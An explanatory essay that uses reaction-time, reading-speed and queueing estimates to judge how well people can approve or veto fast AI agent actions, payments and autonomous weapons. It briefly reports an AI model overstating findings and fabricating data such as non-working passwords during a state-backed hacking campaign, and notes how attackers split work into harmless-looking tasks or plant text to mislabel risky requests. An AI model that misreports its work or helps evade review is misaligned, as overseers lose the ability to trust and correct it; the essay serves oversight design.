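A pen demonstration shows where such figures come from. A person moved a pen back and forth between two lines as fast as possible for five seconds. The pen changed direction 68 times, or once every 74 milliseconds, which is about one motor cycle. But the person made only about 20 corrections to strokes that missed the lines, or one every 250 milliseconds. Each correction takes one cycle of each processor to see the error, decide what to do and adjust the movement, which adds up to 240 milliseconds in the model.

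The length of the cognitive cycle is less certain. Its typical value is about the median of measurements from many tasks, which range from about 25 milliseconds to check one item in memory to 167 milliseconds to count one number silently. An earlier version of the model, in Card and Newell's *Are We Ready for a Cognitive Engineering* (1981), set all three cycles at 100 milliseconds, which makes a simple reaction 60 milliseconds longer. The model is therefore suitable only for rough estimates. It also has no component for attention (the MIT course notes add one in their version), so it describes someone who is already watching the screen.

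### Pressing without reading

Pressing a button when anything appears takes one cycle of each processor, or 240 milliseconds. This is close to the average of 213 milliseconds that Woods and colleagues measured after correcting for their equipment. Using each processor's shortest cycle time gives 105 milliseconds, near the rough minimum of 115 suggested by the research on sprinters. A person responding this fast knows only that something has appeared on the screen, not what it says.

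Now suppose a program has already screened the request and shows a green or red dot. The person has learned to press "approve" for green and "reject" for red. They have to recognise the colour before choosing a button, which adds a cognitive cycle and brings the total to 310 milliseconds. This is within the range that Hick's and Hyman's results imply for two equally likely buttons.

A less direct code takes longer. If every letter means "approve" and every digit means "reject", the person also has to identify the character and decide whether it is a letter or a digit. In the model, each of these steps adds 70 milliseconds, bringing the total to 450 milliseconds.

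Letter-matching experiments support these additions. People take about 70 milliseconds longer to decide that "A" and "a" have the same name than to decide that two identical shapes match, and about another 70 beyond that to decide that two characters are both letters. The model predicts total times less well. In one experiment, matching names took about 525 milliseconds, but the model predicts 380.

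An operator who responds to the dot knows only the program's result, so even one who always responds correctly to the dot's color will approve a fraudulent transfer if it is marked green.

These times assume that a finger already rests on each button. Otherwise, the person also has to reach the right one. Fitts's law, named after the American psychologist Paul Fitts, estimates how long the movement takes:

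*T* = *I* · log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

Here *D* is the distance to the target, *S* is its width and *I* is about 100 milliseconds per bit. A finger would take about 250 milliseconds to reach a button 10 centimetres away and 2 centimetres wide. Card, Moran and Newell tested the formula informally on a pocket calculator. It predicted that moving a key from two inches away to one inch away would save 90 milliseconds per press, and the actual saving was 70 milliseconds.

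Using a mouse takes longer. Card, Moran and Newell also developed the keystroke-level model, which estimates how long practised users take to do routine computer tasks. Kieras (1993) explains in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times* that the designer lists every action a task requires, such as a key press or a mouse movement, and adds up their standard times. The standard time for pointing at something with a mouse is 1.1 seconds, more than three times as long as the whole response to the coloured dot.

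### Reading the request

*How many words do we read per minute* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 60-word request takes 15.1 seconds to read. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need 12.0 to 20.6 seconds.

People read fiction faster than non-fiction, at 260 words a minute, because its words are shorter. A request full of company names and account numbers may therefore take longer to read than ordinary non-fiction. People also read more slowly in a second language and in old age. Listening would not help, because narrators read audiobooks at 140 to 180 words a minute, so 60 words would take 20 to 26 seconds.

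An approver also has to notice if something is wrong, and some older reading tests required this too. The American psychologist Miles Tinker gave students 30-word paragraphs that each contained one word that did not fit. In one, a person goes out to buy shoes and realises that they forgot to visit the flower shop. Students found the wrong word in about 18 paragraphs in 1.75 minutes, a rate of 309 words a minute, but Tinker had deliberately chosen very easy texts.

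A similar test with longer and harder paragraphs gave much lower rates, 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978. At those rates, a 60-word request would take 23 to 28 seconds. These times are slightly too long, because they include the time students spent marking the words, but 15 seconds still seems optimistic for someone looking for a mistake in a demanding text.

The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that people have five reading speeds for different purposes, including 450 words a minute for skimming and 650 for scanning for a particular word. Brysbaert found no evidence for separate speeds, apart from the difference between reading a text and scanning it. At Carver's scanning speed, a hurried approver would get through 60 words in about 5.5 seconds.

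Eye movements point to a similar limit. When people read, their eyes stop about once every 230 milliseconds. If they took in two and a half words at each stop, as good readers can, they would read 652 words a minute, and 60 words would again take about 5.5 seconds. Someone who approves a 60-word request faster than this has probably not looked at all of it, so a supervisor can use approval times to check for requests that weren't fully read.

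After reading, the person has to choose a button and press it. This takes two cognitive cycles and one motor cycle, or 0.2 seconds, which brings the total to about 15.3 seconds. Better equipment or training that saved 50 milliseconds would shorten the approval by about 0.3 per cent, while cutting ten words from the request would save 2.5 seconds.

### Weighing the consequences

To judge the transfer, the approver also needs facts that are not in the request. The keystroke-level model allows 1.35 seconds each time a user pauses to think before the next action. If the approver checks three facts from memory, such as the debt, the amount and the employee's permission, one pause for each adds about four seconds.

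| What the person does | What they can know when they press | Fast (s) | Typical (s) | Slow (s) | Typical with a mouse (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses at any signal | Something has appeared | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Follows a learned code | What the program concluded | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 1.4 |
| Reads 60 words | What the request says | 12.1 | 15.3 | 21.0 | 16.4 |
| Reads 60 words and checks three facts | Whether the request fits what they remember | 16.1 | 19.4 | 25.1 | 20.5 |

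The fast column uses the shortest cycle times in the Model Human Processor and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. The slow column uses the longest cycle times and 175 words a minute. The last column adds 1.1 seconds for pointing, except in the first row, where the pointer can already be on the only button. A person who moves the pointer while reading could save most of the pointing time in the last two rows.

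The last row is the least reliable. Its 1.35-second allowance comes from routine computer work, such as editing text, where practised users have little to decide. That may be enough time to recall a familiar supplier. If the approver has to open another record and read 100 words, that alone adds 25 seconds. There is no standard time for harder questions, such as whether the payment would leave the company short of money for wages.

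The request may also need to be longer than 60 words. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, published by Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends giving the reviewer the program's reasoning, its sources and the possible consequences as well as the proposed action. If this came to 600 words, reading it would take two and a half minutes. AWS also advises highlighting the main factors in the decision, which saves time but makes the reviewer depend on whoever chose them.

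### Waiting for approval or allowing a veto

At an approval step, a slow person delays the transfer but does not let it through. The workflow AWS describes pauses until someone answers. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to another reviewer or a manager, or the system falls back on a safe default, which is usually to block the action. An approval step needs this default, because a system that approves requests when time runs out has a veto window instead.

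In a veto window, the person has to learn enough to object before time runs out. At average reading speed, and allowing 0.2 seconds to choose and press, they can read about 11 words in a three-second window, 19 in five seconds and 39 in ten. Even in ten seconds, they would get only about two-thirds of the way through a 60-word request, so they would not see a suspicious detail near the end in time.

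A person could still press "stop" within a quarter of a second of the request appearing, but they wouldn't have read it, so they would stop good transfers as readily as bad ones. A window shorter than the time needed to find the relevant detail therefore gives the person no control over which transfers go ahead. The machine may also need part of that window to receive the command and halt, which leaves the person less time.

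The same issue arises with weapons. In a statement to government experts discussing autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch (2025) pointed out that the control a kill switch gives depends on how much time the operator has. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado jet by mistake. The operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the aircraft and the missile's impact, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

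The army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human action. This was closer to an approval step, but it could protect aircraft only if the person giving a command knew what it would do. In a later incident, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked another friendly aircraft. The officer had either forgotten or never known that this would happen.

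A system can act on a request faster than a person can check it only if the person has decided beforehand, as a sprinter decides to run before the gun goes off. AWS describes systems in which a reviewer approves a type of operation once, and later requests of that type go ahead without further approval. It recommends restricting such permissions to a specific command or resource, making them revocable, and excluding high-risk operations. This removes the delay, but nobody checks the individual requests, so the reviewer has to foresee what might go wrong with them when approving the type.

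### Cancelling a movement that has begun

A person who has decided to press "approve" may notice a warning just before their finger moves. Psychologists use the stop-signal task to measure how quickly people can cancel a response. *A consensus guide to capturing the ability to inhibit actions* (Verbruggen, Aron and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical version. People see an arrow and press the matching left or right key as fast as they can. On a quarter of trials, a pair of crosses replaces the arrow after a short delay, and people have to hold back the response.

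When someone succeeds, there is no movement to time, so researchers have to estimate the stopping time indirectly. They assume a race between two independent processes. One starts with the arrow and leads to the key press, while the other starts with the stop signal and cancels it. The person presses the key if:

reaction time < stop-signal delay + stopping time

Suppose someone's reaction times average 450 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 80, and their stopping time is 220 milliseconds. If the stop signal comes 100 milliseconds after the arrow, they fail to stop about 5 per cent of their reactions, those faster than 320 milliseconds. With a delay of 230 milliseconds, they fail to stop half, and with a delay of 330, about 89 per cent.

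Researchers estimate the stopping time from such results. The computer lengthens the delay after each successful stop and shortens it after each failure, often by 50 milliseconds, until people fail about half the time. If they fail on 45 per cent of stop trials and there were 200 ordinary trials, the 90th fastest ordinary reaction time marks when the stopping process finishes. Subtracting the average delay from that time gives the stopping time, which is typically about 200 to 250 milliseconds in healthy young adults.

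The estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption of a race. People who expect a stop signal may wait for it instead of responding quickly, so Verbruggen and colleagues recommend presenting the signal on only a minority of trials. People sometimes press the key even when the stop signal appears together with the arrow, although they should have plenty of time to stop. The stopping process may never have started on those trials.

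In the experiment, the person succeeds by not moving, but stopping a machine usually requires a movement, such as pressing a button. Pressing "stop" in response to an unmistakable alarm is a simple reaction, which takes about 240 milliseconds according to the Model Human Processor. That time is similar to the stopping time in the experiment only by coincidence.

The more important difference is that the stop signal tells the person what to do, whereas someone watching a machine usually has to work out that it is about to make a mistake, which may mean reading a request and checking facts. The stopping time is therefore relevant to an approver who has started to press the wrong button, but it is little help in deciding how long a veto window should be.

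### A required minimum for autonomous weapons

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives the example of a naval officer who sees a recommendation to attack a fast boat. The system reports 94 per cent confidence, and the officer approves the strike without time to ask about the other 6 per cent.

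The five-second figure draws partly on research about drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the traffic around them. Their understanding improved with more time, but extra time helped less after about seven seconds. As an upper limit, ARI cites research on combat identification, in which people were significantly worse at identifying targets when position information was about ten seconds out of date.

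This evidence supports a minimum of several seconds better than it supports a minimum of exactly five seconds. A driver looks at a familiar kind of scene, while the naval officer may need facts that are not on the screen, such as whether a radio signal really came from the boat. The ten-second result is about old information, so it would limit the time for a decision only if the display stopped updating while the officer was thinking.

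The Patriot case is also hard to reconcile with the proposal. ARI argues that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot understand and override a recommendation, yet it proposes a minimum of five seconds. It replies that five seconds makes judgement possible but does not guarantee it, and that commanders could require longer where civilians are nearby or the target is unclear. By the estimates above, five seconds is enough to read about 19 words and press a button, or to read about 14 words and check one remembered fact.

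The main objection is that a delay would give countries without one an advantage. If China or Russia used weapons that attacked at machine speed, American forces would respond more slowly. ARI replies that American systems already work with delays from slow communications and limited computing power, and that fast air-defence systems, such as Aegis on warships, still leave supervisors a few seconds to intervene.

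This answer is only partly convincing. Forces already cope with some delay, but a required wait might add to it. If supervisors of the fastest systems have less than five seconds, those systems are as much evidence against the rule as for it.

The proposed exceptions are a better response to the objection. The rule would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets or shells, where a delay of seconds could be fatal, and commanders could obtain a waiver for other missions if they notified Congress. The rule would then mainly slow less urgent attacks on people, vehicles or ships. The remaining protection would depend on how often commanders used the waiver.

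A minimum time also doesn't determine what happens when it runs out. If the weapon then fires unless someone objects, the person has five seconds to veto. If the weapon keeps waiting for approval, the person can take longer. ARI wants waiting for approval to be the norm, and a law would have to require this separately from the minimum time.

Others would consider more than time. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, proposes judging human control by geography and discernment as well as time. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) warns that people tend to accept the first target on a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to think it through. ARI says that operators need training, a clear interface and commanders who expect them to question the machine, as well as time.

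An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) suggests making the operator do part of the checking, for example by confirming from other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack. This would probably take much longer than five seconds, and a busy operator might learn to confirm it without looking. But a required check at least directs the operator's attention to a specific question, while a person can sit through a five-second delay without considering the target at all.

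## How many requests one person can approve, and how that compares with machines

A person needs about 15.3 seconds to read and then answer a 60-word transfer request, so they can handle at most 235 an hour. If they also check three remembered facts each time, the maximum falls to about 185. Delays can build up at rates well below these limits, because requests rarely arrive at the moment the person is free.

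### Many requests at once

Even when there is nothing to read, the central bottleneck limits how fast a person can answer a series of signals. Suppose *n* signals appear together and each needs its own two-choice response. Perception (*A*) and execution (*C*) can overlap with other stages, but the selections (*B*) have to follow one another, so the last answer comes after:

*T* = *A* + *nB* + *C*

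With the times used earlier (100, 150 and 100 milliseconds), ten answers take 1,700 milliseconds if the stages overlap and 3,500 milliseconds if they don't. Overlapping the stages cuts the total by about half, but the person still cannot give more than one answer every 150 milliseconds, or about 6.7 a second.

This estimate is probably too optimistic for ten signals. The formula assumes that people can perceive all ten together and remember them while they wait, and it leaves out how much being ready for several tasks slows people down. The experiments behind it used only two signals.

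Overlapping the stages saves only a few tenths of a second per request, which hardly helps when reading each request takes about 15 seconds. A computer can display ten requests at once, but the person will need about two and a half minutes to answer them all and will not start reading the last one for more than two minutes.

### Requests that arrive at random

Requests usually arrive one by one, at irregular times. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the approver as a single server, like the teller in Pashler's bank. Let *S* be the time the approver needs for each request and *u* the utilisation, the fraction of the time they are busy. If requests arrive at random and independently of one another, the average wait before the approver starts on a request is:

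*W* = *uS* / (2(1 − *u*))

The formula adds the wait for the current request to the wait for those already in line. The approver is busy with probability *u* when a new request arrives, and if so, half of the current request remains on average, so the first wait averages *uS*/2. The second averages *uW*. Therefore *W* = *uS*/2 + *uW*, and solving for *W* gives the formula.

Suppose each request takes 10 seconds, enough to read about 39 words and press a button, and one arrives every 12 seconds on average. The person is then busy 10/12 of the time, or 83 per cent. The average request waits 25 seconds and gets its answer after 35 seconds. The wait comes entirely from uneven arrivals, because no request would wait if they arrived exactly 12 seconds apart.

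| Average time between requests (s) | Utilisation (%) | Average wait (s) | Average time to answer (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| 15 | 67 | 10 | 20 |
| 12 | 83 | 25 | 35 |
| 11 | 91 | 50 | 60 |
| 10.5 | 95 | 100 | 110 |

If requests average more than one every 10 seconds, the queue grows without limit. At one every 9 seconds, 400 arrive each hour and the approver can answer only 360. After eight hours, 320 requests are waiting, and a new one waits about 53 minutes.

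The formula also assumes that every request takes the same time to review. If some take much longer than others, waits get longer even if the average review time is still 10 seconds. If review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones, the average wait doubles to 50 seconds.

A long queue tempts people to hurry. If the approver in the example skips about eight words per request, and so spends 8 seconds on each instead of 10, the average wait falls from 25 seconds to 8 and the total time to an answer falls from 35 seconds to 16. A manager who tracked only the length of the queue would think the approver had improved, and would not know that the approver was reading less of each request.

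Time spent in the queue also counts against a veto window. If actions go ahead after 30 seconds and the average request needs 35, many will go ahead before the approver has finished reading about them.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits per second. They based this on how many different outcomes a person can choose between in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task, such as how hard a typist strikes a key. This rate may limit how much faster people could take in requests if the requests were presented better.

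An expert typist copies 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. Slow fingers do not seem to be the reason this rate is so low. In blindfolded speedcubing, people inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a person must take in about 65 bits to memorize one. A record holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which gives 11.8 bits per second for perception and memory alone.

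Rates for other activities vary more than the round figure suggests. Zheng and Meister list about 5 bits per second for choice reactions like Hick's, 18 for memorising a shuffled deck of cards, 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. The speech figure is too high because it counts some of the redundancy in language. They consider many of their estimates reliable only to within a factor of two. Errors of that size matter little for their main argument, which is that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, over 100 million times as much as the person uses.

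Two other studies suggest that there is no single rate for all tasks. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain a signal was and how long people saw it, and estimated the capacity of cognitive control at about 3 to 4 bits per second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people processed unpredictable information at a higher rate when the task was harder.

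A broader objection is that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025 called *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Sauerbrei had told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, and approving a transfer is a conscious task.

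Most of the work in approving a request is reading and judging it, and the bits in the final answer don't measure that work. Dividing 10 bits per second by the bits in an approval therefore overstates how fast a person can approve requests. It gives ten approvals a second if the two buttons are equally likely, or about 70 if 98 per cent of requests are sound (0.14 bits each), which is faster than anyone can check them.

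It makes more sense to apply the rate to the request itself. Sixty words of five letters carry about 300 bits, which would take 30 seconds to read at 10 bits per second. People read 60 words in about 15 seconds, so the estimate is off by a factor of two, as Zheng and Meister warn. Unpredictable details take up more of the capacity than ordinary text of the same length. A random ten-digit account number carries 33 bits, about as much as six or seven ordinary words.

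The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much the reader understands. Jiang (2026) points out in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that a short sentence can convey a lot when both people share a language, a history and a situation. "Same as last month" may be enough for an approver who remembers last month's payment, but a new employee would have to look it up.

The estimate is a reason to doubt that a direct link between brain and computer would solve the problem. Zheng and Meister predict that people would communicate through such a link at about 10 bits per second, the same rate as by telephone. Jiang expects more electrodes to reduce errors and speed up execution, but thinks they will do less to help people form their next choice faster. He also notes that people sometimes prepare an action and then cancel it. A device that detected a prepared "approve" and sent it immediately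 would take away the approver's chance to reconsider, and would save only a fraction of a second out of 15.

### One machine step and a whole operation

Automated trading has long produced events that are over before anyone can understand them. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012) examined the prices of many stocks between 2006 and 2011, recorded to the millisecond, and found frequent crashes lasting less than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes lasting less than 950. In 650 milliseconds, a person can press a button in response to an alarm but can read only two or three words about what is happening.

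Such events depend on liquidity, which is how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, as well as on speed. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) compared them across different years in the US stock market and found that liquidity played the dominant role. The paper also notes that fast automated trading makes intervention extremely difficult.

Other machine operations take hours but consist of very fast steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an attack on about 30 organisations, which the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. At its peak, the AI carried out several operations per second. At three operations per second, a person who had to read 60 words about each would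 need 46 seconds to review one second of the AI's work.

The attackers approved only a few important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a network to breaking into it and which data to take. Anthropic gives times for two examples.

| Part of the attack | AI's work | Human review and approval |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and using it to break in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
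| Extracting and sorting data from a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

People can direct a machine that takes several steps per second if they approve whole stages of its work, but they then depend on what the machine reports. When attackers used Claude this way, it often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, such as passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results carefully.

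When a stage of such an attack lasts hours, defenders have more than enough time to read a warning and press a button, but recognizing the attack is difficult. The attackers divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own, so someone who approved them one at a time might have accepted them all. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was so sustained, then spent ten days mapping its full extent and banning accounts as it found them.

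### Ways to keep a person in charge

Bhasker (2026), in *The Accelerated Swivel Chair*, argues that human oversight does not keep pace with AI systems that produce thousands of recommendations and decisions an hour, and that reviewers end up approving them without really checking. This is an opinion piece with no measurements, but arithmetic supports the point about capacity. If 3,000 requests arrived in an hour, one person spending 10 seconds on each would need more than eight hours to review them.

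One response is to group requests and ask for a single approval for each group. If the approver still reads every request in a group of ten, this saves only nine button presses, or about two seconds out of two and a half minutes. Grouping saves a lot of time only when a summary replaces the individual requests, and a summary can hide a bad one. If 2 per cent of requests are bad and they occur independently, a group of ten has an 18 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a group of 50 has a 64 per cent chance. Grouping also adds delay. With one request every 12 seconds, the first in a group of ten waits 108 seconds on average for the group to fill.

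Grouping requests works better when they are related. Ten payments that make up one purchase may be easier to judge together, and a problem that is hard to see in any single payment may be obvious from the total.

Approving rules in advance can reduce the number of requests much further. If rules settle 90 per cent of the 3,000 requests, the approver gets one every 12 seconds on average, as in the queueing example. But the rules will probably settle the easy requests and leave the hard ones. If those take 12 seconds each instead of 10, the approver can no longer keep up.

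The rules also have to send the right requests to a person. AWS recommends letting an AI agent read data without approval, asking one reviewer to approve low-risk changes, and setting stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against relying on a language model to sort the requests if the model sees the same untrusted text as the agent, because an attacker could write something that causes it to label a dangerous request as low-risk. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate this way, but they miss dangers that nobody foresaw. They can also allow a series of steps that are each permitted but harmful together.

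When harm can occur within a second, protection must be in place before the action starts. An automatic hold stops the machine as soon as it crosses a limit, such as ten transfers in a minute, and a person then decides whether it may continue. The person's reaction time doesn't affect how much damage occurs before the stop, so they can take as long as they need to investigate.

Holds also have drawbacks. If 1 per cent of 3,000 hourly requests trigger a hold by mistake and each takes two minutes to investigate, the false alarms will occupy one person full-time. Raising the limit reduces false alarms but allows more harm before a hold begins, and an attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a system is shooting down an incoming rocket. Holds therefore suit actions that can safely wait, such as most payments.

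Adding reviewers lets people keep checking individual requests. At 10 seconds each, 3,000 requests an hour would need at least nine reviewers, and ten would each be busy 83 per cent of the time. If one request arrived every 12 seconds, adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average wait from 25 seconds to about one. Each review would still take 10 seconds, so a five-second veto window would be too short however many reviewers there were.

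A company can also have two people check the same request, which doubles the work. If each misses 10 per cent of bad requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of bad requests will get past both. The benefit is likely to be smaller in practice, because they may read the same misleading summary or each may rely on the other to be careful.

When reviewers share a queue, a harmful sequence can be harder to spot because its steps may go to different people. The company could instead send all requests from one operation to the same person. With two reviewers who each receive a separate random stream averaging one request every 24 seconds, the average wait would rise from about one second to about 3.6 seconds, a small delay in exchange for letting one person see the whole operation.
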